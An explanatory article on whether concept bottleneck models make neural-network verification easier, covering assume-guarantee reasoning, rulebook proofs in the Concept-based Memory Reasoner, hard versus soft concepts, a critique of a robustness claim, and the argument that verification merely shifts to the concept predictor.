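# Whether concept bottlenecks relocate or remove the problem of verifying a neural network

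## What a concept bottleneck model is and what verifying one involves

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that computes its output in two steps. The first step turns a raw input, usually an image, into values for a short list of concepts that people have chosen and named, such as "bone spur" or "red light". The second step computes the output from those values alone, which makes the list of concepts a bottleneck between the input and the output.

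The design interests people who want mathematical proofs about what a neural network will do. The first step is normally a large network with millions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), while the second can be a weighted sum or a handful of logical rules, small enough to prove things about. People disagree about whether a proof about the second step makes the whole model easier to verify or leaves the hard part, verifying the large network, still to be done.

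### The two-step model

Models that recognised faces or animals through named attributes existed by 2009, but end-to-end networks, which go straight from pixels to output, soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the idea and gave it its usual form. Each training example consists of an image $x$, labels $c$ for $k$ concepts, and the correct output $y$. The model computes $f(g(x))$, where the concept predictor $g$ maps the image to $k$ numbers and the decision layer $f$ maps those numbers to the output. The predicted concepts $g(x)$ can differ from the true concepts $c$, which describe what is in the scene.

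Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. To grade arthritis in knee x-rays, they used 10 concepts that radiologists already assess, with a standard image network (ResNet-18) as $g$ and a small three-layer network as $f$. To identify a bird's species among 200, they used 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour, with a larger image network (Inception-v3) as $g$ and a single linear layer as $f$. The best bottleneck models came close to end-to-end networks, with slightly lower error on the x-rays (0.418 against 0.441, on a scale from 0 to 3) and slightly higher error on the birds (19.9% misidentified against 17.5%). *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works, found that $g$ is still typically a high-capacity network and $f$ is by far most often a linear layer, with symbolic rules a minority.

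Developers can train the pair in three ways. In *independent* training they fit $g$ to the concept labels and, separately, fit $f$ to the true concepts. In use, $f$ then receives predicted concepts, whose errors played no part in its training. In *sequential* training they fit $g$ first, freeze it, and fit $f$ to its outputs, so that $f$ can adjust to the mistakes $g$ tends to make. In *joint* training they fit both at once, minimising

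$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big],$$

where $L_Y$ measures the error of the final output, $L_{C_j}$ the error on concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. With $\lambda$ at zero this is ordinary end-to-end training, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches the sequential method. On the birds, joint training cut the error to 19.9%, from about 24% for the other two. The gain has a price. The task error now pulls on the concept values too, so a number with the label "black wing" is a compromise between the presence of a black wing and whatever helps to pick the species.

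The values that $g$ passes to $f$ also come in different kinds. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, call a model hard if $f$ accepts only 0 or 1 for each concept, usually obtained by thresholding a probability, and soft if $f$ accepts the probability itself. In their classification models, Koh and colleagues instead connected $f$ to the raw scores from which the probabilities are computed, which can be any real number. This choice determines which inputs a proof about $f$ must cover: $2^k$ points for hard concepts, the cube $[0,1]^k$ for soft ones, and an unbounded space for raw scores. Most published models use continuous values, which can also carry information beyond the concepts they name, a problem known as leakage.

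Since the image affects the output only through the concept values, a person can overwrite one of them and recompute. A radiologist who recognises a "bone spur" as an artefact of the x-ray can correct that value, and $f$ produces a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by copying in the true values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections help only to the extent that the model's concept values match the actual condition of the knee. In a joint model with $\lambda$ set very low, the predicted concepts had drifted so far from their labels that putting in the true values made the grades slightly worse.

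### A driving model

Consider a car whose camera feeds a concept bottleneck model with three hard concepts: "red light", "car in front" and "pedestrian". The decision layer outputs "brake" if any of them is 1:

$$f(c) = \text{brake} \iff c_{\text{red}} = 1 \;\text{ or }\; c_{\text{car}} = 1 \;\text{ or }\; c_{\text{ped}} = 1.$$

In a soft version each concept gets a score between 0 and 1, and $f$ brakes when any score reaches 0.5.

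BDD-OIA, a dataset of frames from driving videos, is a real counterpart to the toy example. Annotators marked 21 yes-or-no concepts and four actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) in the frames. The dataset has about 16,000 labelled training frames, according to *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024). Its stopping rule is that a red light, a stop sign or an obstacle implies "stop", according to *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024).

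The engineers want the car to brake if there is a red light. Stating this requirement in a form that someone could prove requires some technical terms.

### What verifying a neural network means

Verification aims to prove something about a network's output for every input in a region, whereas testing runs the network only on particular inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) states the problem as deciding, given a network $N$, a set $X$ of admissible inputs and a condition $\psi$ on the output, whether $\psi(N(x))$ holds for every $x$ in $X$. The set and the condition together are called the *property*. In practice, a program called a verifier searches for a *counterexample*, an input in $X$ whose output breaks the condition. The property is false if the verifier finds one, and holds if the verifier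 proves that none exists.

The property researchers study most is *local robustness*. A network is locally robust at an image $x_0$ that it classifies correctly if it gives the same class to every image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x_0$. The distance is often the largest change to any single pixel value, so the region contains every image made by changing each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$. A *certificate* establishes local robustness for one input, either by a proof or by a bound with a stated confidence.

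A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example of a sound method that isn't complete. Two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each lie between −1 and 1, and a network computes $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$, then $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$, then $z = y_1 + y_2$. Since $z$ equals $2x_1$, it never exceeds 2. A fast method called interval bound propagation carries only a lower and an upper limit from layer to layer. It calculates that $y_1$ and $y_2$ each lie between −2 and 2, but it doesn't track that both depend on the same inputs, so it concludes that $z$ lies between −4 and 4. Those limits are correct but too loose to prove that $z$ stays below 3.5, so the method returns "unknown". A complete verifier splits the input square into four quarters and repeats the arithmetic on each.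 The upper limit on $z$ is then at most 3 in every quarter, which proves the property. This is called branch-and-bound, and the best current tools run it on graphics processors with tighter bounds.

Verification is hard because a network can have a huge number of linear pieces. Most verification work concerns networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed choice of which units are on and which are off, the whole network is linear and easy to analyse. But *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that $n$ units have up to $2^n$ such patterns, and the aircraft collision-avoidance networks it tested, known as ACAS Xu, had 300 units each. Verification tools can skip most of the patterns, but no known method is fast in every case. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) repairs flaws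 in earlier proofs that the search for a counterexample is NP-complete, which means every known exact method can take exponentially long. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the difficulty persists even with one hidden layer and a single output. So $f$ is easy to verify when it has few inputs and few units, but not merely because its architecture is simple.

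Verification tools have to trade off soundness, completeness and speed, and recent ones usually give up completeness, according to the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). In this year's tool competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, three tools settled all 186 queries about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of about two minutes per query. The original runs had taken anything from seconds to days, and some never finished. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best tool settled 160 of 200 local robustness queries, proving 127 and refuting 33. Its developers had proposed that benchmark and had left out the queries that a simpler method could already prove. The same tool proved all 18 queries on a network with 138 million parameters,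 but some of those queries let only a single pixel vary, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

The traffic-sign benchmark is the closest to the driving model. Its networks classify photographs of German road signs. Of 45 queries, the best tool proved none and refuted 36. Verification gave a definite result in those 36 cases, which was that the network lacked the property, because a slightly altered photograph changes its answer.

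### One rule in three forms

"If there is a red light, brake" can now become three different properties, depending on what "there is a red light" refers to.

| Form | The rule | What it covers | What a proof must examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels and outputs | For every image $x$ within $\varepsilon$ of a given red-light image $x_0$, $f(g(x))$ = brake | A small region around one image | $f$ and $g$ together |
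| Predicted concepts and outputs | For every $c$ with $c_{\text{red}} = 1$, $f(c)$ = brake | Four of the eight possible concept vectors | $f$ alone |
| True concepts and outputs | For every image $x$ of a scene that contains a red light, $f(g(x))$ = brake | All such images | $f$, $g$ and how images relate to the world |

The pixel form is ordinary local robustness. A person has to pick $x_0$ and confirm that it shows a red light, and a proof for a photograph taken at noon does not cover the same junction at dusk. The predicted-concept form is a statement about a tiny function, and its "red light" is an entry in a vector. It would still hold if $g$ never detected a red light.

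The true-concept form is the one the passengers care about, but it is the only one of the three that nobody can write down completely. It needs a condition that picks out exactly the images that show a red light. If engineers had a formula for that condition, they could use it in place of $g$, but they only have labels on a finite number of images.

### Joining the two parts

Engineers who verify large systems have long proved things piece by piece. In *assume-guarantee reasoning* they prove a property of one component under an assumption about another, then discharge the assumption separately. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013), in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*, write the simplest rule like this:

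$$\frac{\langle A \rangle\, M_1\, \langle P \rangle \qquad \langle \text{true} \rangle\, M_2\, \langle A \rangle}{\langle \text{true} \rangle\, M_1 \parallel M_2\, \langle P \rangle}$$

If component $M_1$ has property $P$ whenever its surroundings satisfy $A$, and component $M_2$ satisfies $A$ unconditionally, then the two running together have property $P$. For the driving model, $M_1$ is the decision layer $f$, $M_2$ is the concept predictor $g$, and $A$ is the assumption that $g$ outputs 1 for "red light" whenever the scene contains a red light. The premise about $f$ is then the rule stated in terms of predicted concepts, and the conclusion is the rule stated in terms of true concepts. Getting from one to the other requires the premise about $g$, which must hold for every image of a red light.

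The rule is sound, and Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu note that it is trivially complete because one can always choose $M_2$ itself as the assumption. That choice gains nothing, so they ask for an assumption much smaller than the component it stands for. Concepts meet this requirement, since the assumption about $g$ fits in one sentence while $g$ has millions of parameters, but the assumption can still be very hard to prove.

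The assumption can also be stronger than necessary. For a given $M_1$ and $P$, there is a *weakest assumption*, the condition on the surroundings that is both necessary and sufficient for $P$ to hold. Because the decision layer brakes when any of the three concepts is 1, the weakest assumption here is that $g$ outputs 1 for at least one of them on every red-light image. The system still brakes if $g$ misses the light but detects the car in front, or if $g$ mistakes the light for a pedestrian. Training that rewards only correct braking may never correct that second error, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

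Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, considered nearly the same case, an emergency braking system with a neural network that classifies traffic lights. Their goal was that if the light is red, the car's speed reaches zero within three seconds. Their contract for the brakes and the vehicle was that if the *classifier's output* is red, the car stops within three seconds. For the network, they proposed clustering the training images and using a verifier to prove, for each cluster, that every input within some radius of the centre gets the same label as the centre. The network's contract is the collection of clusters for which the proof succeeds. They did not attempt to prove that every image of a red light is classified as red.

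This replaces the true-concept premise with many small pixel-level premises, so the conclusion holds only for images inside the proved regions. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add a run-time monitor that detects inputs outside the regions and triggers a fail-safe action. The braking system was an illustration on paper. The regions they had proved were for handwritten digits and for ACAS Xu, where they reported 177. An ACAS Xu network takes five numbers as input, while a camera image has hundreds of thousands.

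Current tools divide the work in the same way. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) derives a specification for the network alone from a safety property of the whole system, passes it to a specialised solver, and proves the rest in a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. For the solver to use it, the specification must be a formula over the network's inputs and outputs. "Distance below 500 metres" can be written this way when distance is one of the inputs, but "the scene contains a red light" cannot when the inputs are pixels.

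## What a proof about the decision layer establishes

A decision layer receives concept values, so engineers can state its properties in terms of concepts without describing images at all. Suppose they prove that $f$ has a property $\varphi$ at every concept vector in some set $C$, and that $g$ can only output vectors in $C$. Then

$$\forall c \in C:\ \varphi\big(c, f(c)\big) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \forall x:\ \varphi\big(g(x), f(g(x))\big),$$

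because $g(x)$ is always one of the vectors that the proof covers. Nobody needs to know anything else about $g$. The conclusion holds for photographs unlike any in the training set, for white noise and for images that an attacker has altered. Local robustness certificates have nothing like this reach.

The conclusion doesn't mention the scene, so it holds equally well for a predictor that never detects a red light. Barbiero (2025), in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, a Cambridge lecture, uses a rule equivalent to "brake unless concept 1 is on and concept 2 is off". If concept 1 is "green light" and concept 2 is "ambulance", this is sensible driving. If $g$ has learned the two the wrong way round, the same rule keeps the car still in ordinary traffic and sends it through a red light when an ambulance is coming. Every proof about the rule still holds after the swap, but as Barbiero comments,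 "Safety depends on concepts' meaning!"

### The Concept-based Memory Reasoner

The most developed attempt to build a model around such proofs is the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR), which Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, designed so that people could check its decision rules before deployment. A linear decision layer is easy to analyse but too weak for some tasks, and a neural network in its place is hard to analyse. CMR instead learns a list of short logical rules, the rulebook, and has a network choose among them for each image. It computes an output in three steps:

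1. The concept predictor gives a probability to each concept.
2. A second network, the rule selector, gives a probability to each rule in the rulebook. It usually works from features of the image, not from the concepts.
3. The model evaluates the rules on the concepts and averages the results, weighted by the selector's probabilities.

Each rule is a conjunction in which every concept is positive (must be present), negative (must be absent) or irrelevant. Barbiero works through the rule "not $c_1$, and $c_2$" for concept probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. The first concept contributes $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, the second 0.9, and the irrelevant third 1, so the rule's value is $0.8 \times 0.9 \times 1 = 0.72$.

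During training, each concept has a probability for each possible role, and the model learns these probabilities along with its other parameters. After training, it keeps only the most likely role for each concept, so the rulebook becomes a fixed, readable list.

Since the selector sees the image, the concept list doesn't limit CMR's accuracy. Debot and colleagues tested it on CelebA, which has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces labelled with 40 attributes. They used three attributes (wavy hair, black hair, male) as outputs and the others as concepts. CMR got all three outputs right on 63.2% of images, compared with 65.3% for a network without concepts and 49.0% for a hard bottleneck with a linear layer. CMR is not strictly a concept bottleneck model, because information can reach the output through the selector without passing through the concepts.

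### Turning the rulebook into a formula

The selector is a neural network that nobody has verified, so a proof can't assume that it chooses well. Debot and colleagues get around this by replacing the selector with free variables. For each rule $j$ they introduce a variable $s_j$, true when the selector picks that rule, and require only that exactly one of them is true. Their example has two concepts and two rules, "$c_1$" and "$c_1$ and not $c_2$". The whole decision process becomes

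$$(s_1 \oplus s_2) \;\wedge\; \big(y \Leftrightarrow (s_1 \wedge c_1) \vee (s_2 \wedge c_1 \wedge \neg c_2)\big),$$

where $\oplus$ means "one or the other but not both" and $y$ is the output. A property follows from this formula if no assignment of true and false makes the formula true and the property false. A model checker, a program that searches for such an assignment, can settle the question automatically. With eight combinations of concepts and selected rule, the example is small enough to write out:

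| $c_1$ | $c_2$ | Output if the selector picks rule 1 | Output if it picks rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

"If $y$ then $c_1$" follows, since the output is 0 in both rows where $c_1$ is 0. "If $c_1$ then $y$" does not follow, because the last row with rule 2 is a counterexample. In general, the formula determines the output for a concept vector only if every rule gives the same output there. Otherwise, the output depends on which rule the selector picks.

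Suppose CMR learned the braking rules "red light", "car in front" and "pedestrian" for the driving model. Although these resemble the safe decision layer from before, they do not guarantee that the model brakes when it reports a red light, because the selector might pick the "car in front" rule when the road ahead is empty. A proof would require every braking rule in the book to hold whenever "red light" is 1, and only the rule "red light" itself and the rule that always brakes meet that condition. The engineers would do better to make the output "go". If every rule for "go" contains "not red light", the model cannot output "go" when it reports a red light, whichever rule the selector picks. CMR's rules are better suited to proving that an output never appears in the wrong circumstances than that it always appears in the right ones.

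### What the checks covered

Debot and colleagues checked one property on each of two datasets, using a simple checker that goes through all the concept assignments.

On MNIST+, the input is a pair of images of handwritten digits and the output is their sum. The 20 concepts represent the ten possible digits for each image. CMR learned exactly the rules of addition, with one rule for each pair of digits. The property to be verified was that the model never outputs a sum while reporting two different digits for the same image. It holds, and Debot and colleagues point out that one can also see this by reading the rules. The property could hardly have failed in this model, because the concept predictor's ten scores for an image add up to 1, so no two can both exceed the 50% threshold.

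The same rulebook supports a more useful property, that the model outputs 7 only if the two digits it predicted add up to 7. This rules out arithmetic errors on every possible input, but the model can still misclassify a digit. It was wrong on about 2.75% of the test pairs, and all of those answers satisfy both properties.

On CelebA, with a 12-concept version, the property was that a person reported as bald does not get the output "wavy hair". The rulebook contains three rules for wavy hair, and two of them include "not bald". The third requires all 12 concepts at once, including "bald", "bangs", "blond hair" and "brown hair". Debot and colleagues set that rule aside as one that can never hold, since nobody is both bald and blond. But the formula doesn't include that fact, so as written it has a counterexample in which all 12 concepts are 1 and the selector picks the third rule.

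So the proof rests on an assumption about $g$. The assumption is very weak, since it excludes only one of the 4,096 possible concept vectors, but the architecture does not guarantee it because this predictor scores each concept separately. A run-time check for that vector would remove the need for the assumption. Changing "bald" from positive to negative in the third rule would also remove it, because the property would then follow from the rulebook alone.

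The rules for "male" have the same shape. Two include "not bald", and the third requires all 12 concepts. The argument that proves "bald implies not wavy hair" therefore also proves "bald implies not male", which is close to the opposite of the truth. The formal method works well here because it exposes a fault that covers every image the model labels as bald. But someone has to think of checking this second property, and a checker given only the wavy-hair property would report success on the same model.

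The corresponding property fails for black hair because one of the rules requires only the absence of arched eyebrows, blond hair and blur. The model can therefore label someone as bald and still output "black hair".

In all these properties, "bald" means that $g$ predicted baldness. CMR's concept predictions on CelebA had an average accuracy of 86.8% across the concepts. The proof does not protect a bald person whom $g$ classifies as not bald.

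### Rules between concepts

*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor model, the Hierarchical Concept Memory Reasoner (H-CMR), which extends the rules to the concepts themselves. A network predicts a few source concepts from the image, and the model derives the rest step by step from rules such as "black throat if not yellow throat". For each derived concept, a selector again chooses among several learned rules. To prevent circular rules, the model learns an ordering of the concepts and allows each rule to refer only to concepts earlier in the ordering than the one it derives.

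The translation into a formula works as before, and it can now cover relations between concepts. The paper's example is a guarantee that whenever the model predicts "black wings", it predicts neither "white wings" nor "pigeon". Such a guarantee could supply the assumption missing from the CelebA check. If every rule for "blond hair" contained "not bald", the model could never predict both "blond hair" and "bald". The paper describes this kind of verification but does not report doing it.

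These guarantees ensure that the predicted concepts are consistent with each other, but not that they match the image. The source concepts still come from an unverified network, and if that network predicts one of them incorrectly, the rules can spread the error to everything derived from it.

### When the selector decides everything

CMR is accurate, but a theorem in the original CMR paper limits what the proofs establish. Debot and colleagues show there that the model can imitate any yes-or-no classifier, whatever its concepts are. The argument needs only a rule that is always true, a rule that requires every concept to be present, and a rule that requires every concept to be absent. To output 1, the selector picks the first rule. To output 0, it picks the second if at least one concept is below 50%, and the third otherwise. The concepts then have no influence on the answer, and the paper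 acknowledges that the selector becomes a stand-in for the output.

Two rules are enough for H-CMR: "the output is 1 if concept $k$ is present" and "the output is 1 if concept $k$ is absent". Whatever $g$ outputs for concept $k$, one rule gives 1 and the other gives 0.

With the three trivial rules, both outputs are possible at every concept vector, so the formula implies only what is true of every model's output. The checker returns a counterexample to any substantive property. An engineer who insists on a proof will therefore not be misled by a model that ignores its concepts.

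CMR did learn such rulebooks. With "5 o'clock shadow" as its only CelebA concept, it learned the rules "always", "if there is a shadow" and "if there is no shadow" for each of the three outputs, and its accuracy stayed high. For a set of restaurant reviews with 12 concepts about food, service, ambience and noise, the rules for "negative" include one that is always true and several that require the food to be both good and bad. Those rules allow either output at every concept vector, and so do the rules for "positive", so nothing can be proved about either output, although the model classified the reviews with 85.1% accuracy.

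The 12-concept CelebA model lies in between. Its three rules for wavy hair force the output to 0 at 3,911 of the 4,096 concept vectors and leave the choice to the selector at the other 185. The rules may control a smaller share of faces than of vectors, because the 185 include the vector with no concepts present and many with only one or two. Ordinary faces are more likely to produce these than vectors with nine or ten.

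*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures how much such models depend on information that bypasses the concepts, which for CMR means the selector's choice. Debot and Marra replaced that choice with one that doesn't depend on the image and counted how often the output stayed the same. The outputs of models trained only for accuracy, including CMR, often changed. Adding a training penalty for this dependence made the outputs change less often.

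CMR depended on its selector even in digit addition, where the concepts contain everything needed. A likely reason is that eight pairs of digits add up to 7, each with its own rule. A selector that has no information about which pair is present has to spread its weight over all eight, so the right rule gets too little weight to produce the answer. Debot and Marra fixed this by changing how CMR learns its rules, and the new version was nearly perfect on both accuracy and independence from the selector.

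A proof that covers every choice of rule still holds when the model depends heavily on its selector. A CMR model with the addition rulebook can fail to output 7 because its selector picked the wrong rule, but it can't output 7 when the reported digits add up to 8.

### Hard and soft concepts

A proof about $f$ applies to the whole model only if $g$ always outputs vectors that the proof covers. The CMR formula covers only concepts that are true or false, and in their experiments Debot and colleagues converted every concept probability to true or false at a 50% threshold, mainly to prevent leakage. If the model passes on the probabilities instead, a property that holds for true-or-false concepts can fail.

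Suppose a driving model has one concept, "red light", and a decision layer that brakes only when the concept's score exceeds 0.8. The requirement is "if a red light is present, brake", and a concept counts as present when its score is above 0.5. A checker that assumes hard concepts tests only the scores 0 and 1. At 0 no red light is present, and at 1 the car brakes, so the property passes the check. But every score above 0.5 and up to 0.8 is a counterexample that the checker does not test. At 0.6, for example, the red light counts as present and the car does not brake.

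For a linear decision layer, covering the soft case costs almost nothing. Say the car brakes when $w \cdot c + b > 0$ and the weight on "red light" is positive. The worst case has "red light" barely above 0.5, every concept with a negative weight at 1, and every other concept at 0, so the property holds if

$$b + \tfrac{1}{2}\, w_{\text{red}} + \sum_{j \neq \text{red}} \min(w_j, 0) \;\ge\; 0.$$

In the example, $w_{\text{red}} = 1$ and $b = -0.8$. Half the weight plus $b$ is $-0.3$, so the property fails. The hard check uses the full weight, which gives $+0.2$.

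If $f$ takes unbounded raw scores, as in Koh and colleagues' classification models, the property fails for every linear layer that gives any weight to another concept, because a large enough score for that concept can always outweigh the red light.

CMR's rules show the same effect in one direction only. Under the paper's formula for using the probabilities directly, which produced the 0.72 above, the rule "not $c_1$, and $c_2$" with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 has the value $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$. Both conditions hold at the 50% threshold, but the output falls just below it, so a proof that these conditions always produce the output would no longer apply. Properties of the opposite form, that an output requires a condition, still hold. If every rule for "go" contains "not red light", no rule's value can exceed 1 minus the probability of a red light, and neither can their weighted average.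 An output above 0.5 therefore requires the red-light probability to be below 0.5.

### A robustness claim for the decision layer

Engineers can also ask how far the concept values would have to move before $f$ changes its answer. For a linear layer that scores each class as $w_i \cdot c + b_i$, there is an exact formula. If the layer currently chooses class $y$, the shortest change that alters the choice has length

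$$\rho(c) = \min_{t \neq y} \frac{(w_y - w_t)\cdot c + b_y - b_t}{\lVert w_y - w_t \rVert_2}.$$

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, proposes a training method called SPECTRA that adds a reward for making this distance large. The experiments used 15 of the 200 bird species in Koh and colleagues' dataset, with 312 soft concepts. As the weight on the reward grows, so does the reported distance:

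| Weight on the reward | Accuracy | Reported smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | about 49 million |

Sridhar's headline claim, that the smallest successful change rises from 0.46 to over 4,200 while accuracy stays within 2.2% of the baseline, combines figures from different models. The model that reaches 4,249.58 has lost more than ten points of accuracy, while the smallest successful change is 14.30 for the model whose accuracy is nearly unchanged.

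The larger figure, 4,249, cannot be a distance between concept vectors. With 312 concepts between 0 and 1, no two vectors are more than $\sqrt{312} \approx 17.7$ apart. If no change shorter than 4,249 altered the output, $f$ would name the same species for every concept vector that $g$ can produce, and the model would be right on about 1 in 15 images, not 61.6% of them. For any model that names at least two species, a change of at most 17.7 is enough to alter the output from any concept vector.

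The algorithm may be part of the explanation. By default, it solves for a change that puts the target class ahead of every other class by exactly the same margin, rather than for the shortest change. This can require a much longer step, and nothing keeps the result between 0 and 1. Sridhar also calls the reported quantity a "relative" norm without defining the term.

A layer can earn a high reward without being useful. If the concept weights of all classes become nearly equal while the constants $b_i$ still differ, the denominator in the formula shrinks towards zero and the distance grows without limit. The layer is then robust because its choice of class barely depends on the concepts. The fall in accuracy to 46.0% at the largest reward weight is consistent with a drift in that direction.

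A distance of 14.30 fits inside the cube but is surprisingly large. It corresponds to completely reversing about 204 of the 312 concepts, so any image that the model assigns to a different species would have to differ at least that much in its reported attributes. The baseline distance of 0.46 corresponds to changing one concept by less than half its range. If these distances are right, SPECTRA makes $f$ far more tolerant of errors in $g$, which would be a real gain for the decision layer.

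A guarantee against attacks on pixels also depends on how strongly $g$ reacts to its input. Sridhar assumes that $g$ has a *Lipschitz constant* $L$, which means that a pixel change of length $d$ moves the concept vector by at most $L \cdot d$. Moving the concepts by $\rho$ then requires a pixel change of at least $\rho / L$. This bound is correct, but it is weak if $L$ is large, and Sridhar doesn't measure $L$ for any of the models. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for such a network, changing every value by one step out of 255 is invisible and has length about 1.5. With $\rho = 14.30$, the bound rules out an attack of that size only if $L$ is below about 9.4. If $L$ were 1,000, the bound would cover changes only up to a length of about 0.014.

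A larger $\rho$ also does not guarantee a larger pixel bound, because SPECTRA trains $g$ and $f$ together. The distance is 31 times as large for the model with 70.2% accuracy as for the baseline. If $L$ also grew by a factor of 31 during training, the bound on pixel changes would be unchanged.

Sridhar also states a stronger theorem, without proof, that is false. It claims that if one concept change is longer than another, the pixel change needed to produce it is also longer, by at least the difference divided by $L$. A predictor that maps two inputs to $(0.1\,x_1,\ x_2)$ is a counterexample with $L = 1$. Moving the first concept by 1 takes an input change of 10, while moving the second by 2 takes an input change of only 2. An attacker can choose the concepts that move with small input changes, and the distance $\rho$ doesn't identify which ones those are.

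The direct evidence on pixels is two example images, both of albatrosses. In one, an attack optimised against the model changed the baseline's answer, and in the other, random noise did. The SPECTRA model kept its answer both times. Sridhar reports no success rate for pixel attacks over the test set, so the experiments don't show whether the trained model is harder to fool through its input.

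## The argument that the verification problem has only moved

Proofs about a rulebook and distances between concept vectors both start from the outputs of the concept predictor $g$. Anyone who wants to know whether the car brakes at red lights still has to trust $g$, the large network that made verification hard. A sceptic can therefore make the relocation claim, that the bottleneck moves the problem to another part of the model without making it smaller.

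### The premises

No single publication sets out the whole argument. What follows is a reconstruction:

1. The property people want is about the scene: if there is a red light, the car brakes.
2. A proof about the decision layer $f$ is about predicted concepts.
3. To get from predicted concepts to the scene, $g$ must be right on every input in scope.
4. $g$ holds nearly all the parameters, and nobody has verified it.

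So a proof about $f$ leaves the burden on $g$, as heavy as before.

Several papers make parts of this argument. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), a study of the car industry's safety standard, considers specifying "pedestrian" as something with legs, arms, a torso and a head. This definition is precise, but each of its terms is as hard to specify as "pedestrian". *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing systems with learned components, calls a formal specification of perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible". In *CAMUS* (2019), Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues divide "do not run over pedestrians" into "all pedestrians are detected" and "all detected pedestrians are avoided", which is the same division as between $g$ and $f$. They remark that anyone who could read the number and positions of pedestrians from an image without mistakes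 would already have solved safe driving.

The CelebA check is enough to support the second premise, because "bald" there meant only that $g$ had predicted baldness. For the third, *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) argues that a guarantee covers the user's requirement only if the formal specification captures that requirement and the model's computations are consistent with the meaning of its symbols.

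These authors don't all draw the sceptic's conclusion. Girard-Satabin and colleagues recommend splitting perception from reasoning, for reasons that bear on the fourth premise.

### Where the parameters are

*Concepts Worth Having* (2026) includes a bird classifier with a ResNet-18 as the image network $g$ and a linear layer $f$ that computes the species from the concepts. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters. With 312 concepts and 15 species, as in Sridhar's experiments, $f$ has a weight for each pair of concept and species and a constant for each species. That makes $312 \times 15 + 15 = 4{,}695$ parameters, about 0.04% of the model. The last layer of $g$ alone, which would turn 512 image features into 312 concept scores, has 34 times as many parameters as $f$.

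Parameter counts are only a rough guide to how hard a system is to verify, but in one system close to the driving model, the difficulty was in the part with the most parameters. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, used one network to detect red lights and cars in front in dashcam images and a second network to choose between accelerating and braking. A small logical circuit then computed the probability that the two networks' outputs obey the rule "if there is a red light or a car in front, brake". The decision to brake comes from the second network, not from the concepts, so the rule checks whether the two networks agree. They treated the whole system as one network and used a verifier to check whether the probability stays above 0.5 when every pixel may change by at most $\varepsilon$.

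They proved this for 96.8% of the test images at $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, for 82.6% at 0.0001, for 6.2% at 0.0005 and for none at 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, all these changes are smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary image (about 0.004), so they would not show up in a stored photograph. Both image networks had only six layers. Manginas and colleagues attributed most of the running time and most of the looseness in the bounds to these networks, and treating the circuit exactly gave nearly identical results.

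In another case from the same study, the reasoning part was the obstacle. The task was to add up several handwritten digits, and the circuit grows with the number of digits. An exact calculation may have to try every combination of lower and upper limits for the network's outputs, which is $2^n$ combinations for $n$ outputs. With five or six digits and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the exact solver did not finish a single case in 72 hours. A faster, approximate method could handle these cases, and it lost little where the two could be compared. With five digits and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it proved 76.7% of cases, while the exact solver proved 78.3%. The relocation claim depends on $f$ being easy to verify. That is true of a linear layer or a short rulebook, but a decision layer that reasons over many uncertain concepts can be hard to verify too.

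### Properties that do not mention the scene

Some useful properties concern only the model's predicted concepts and its actions. For example, engineers can prove from $f$ alone that the car never sets off while its predicted concepts include a red light. Suppose the car logs these concepts and then crashes at a red light. If the log shows "red light = 0", an investigator knows that the fault was in perception. If it shows "red light = 1", the fault must be outside the verified rule, perhaps in the brakes. Without the proof, the investigator would also have to consider that the model detected the light and drove on anyway.

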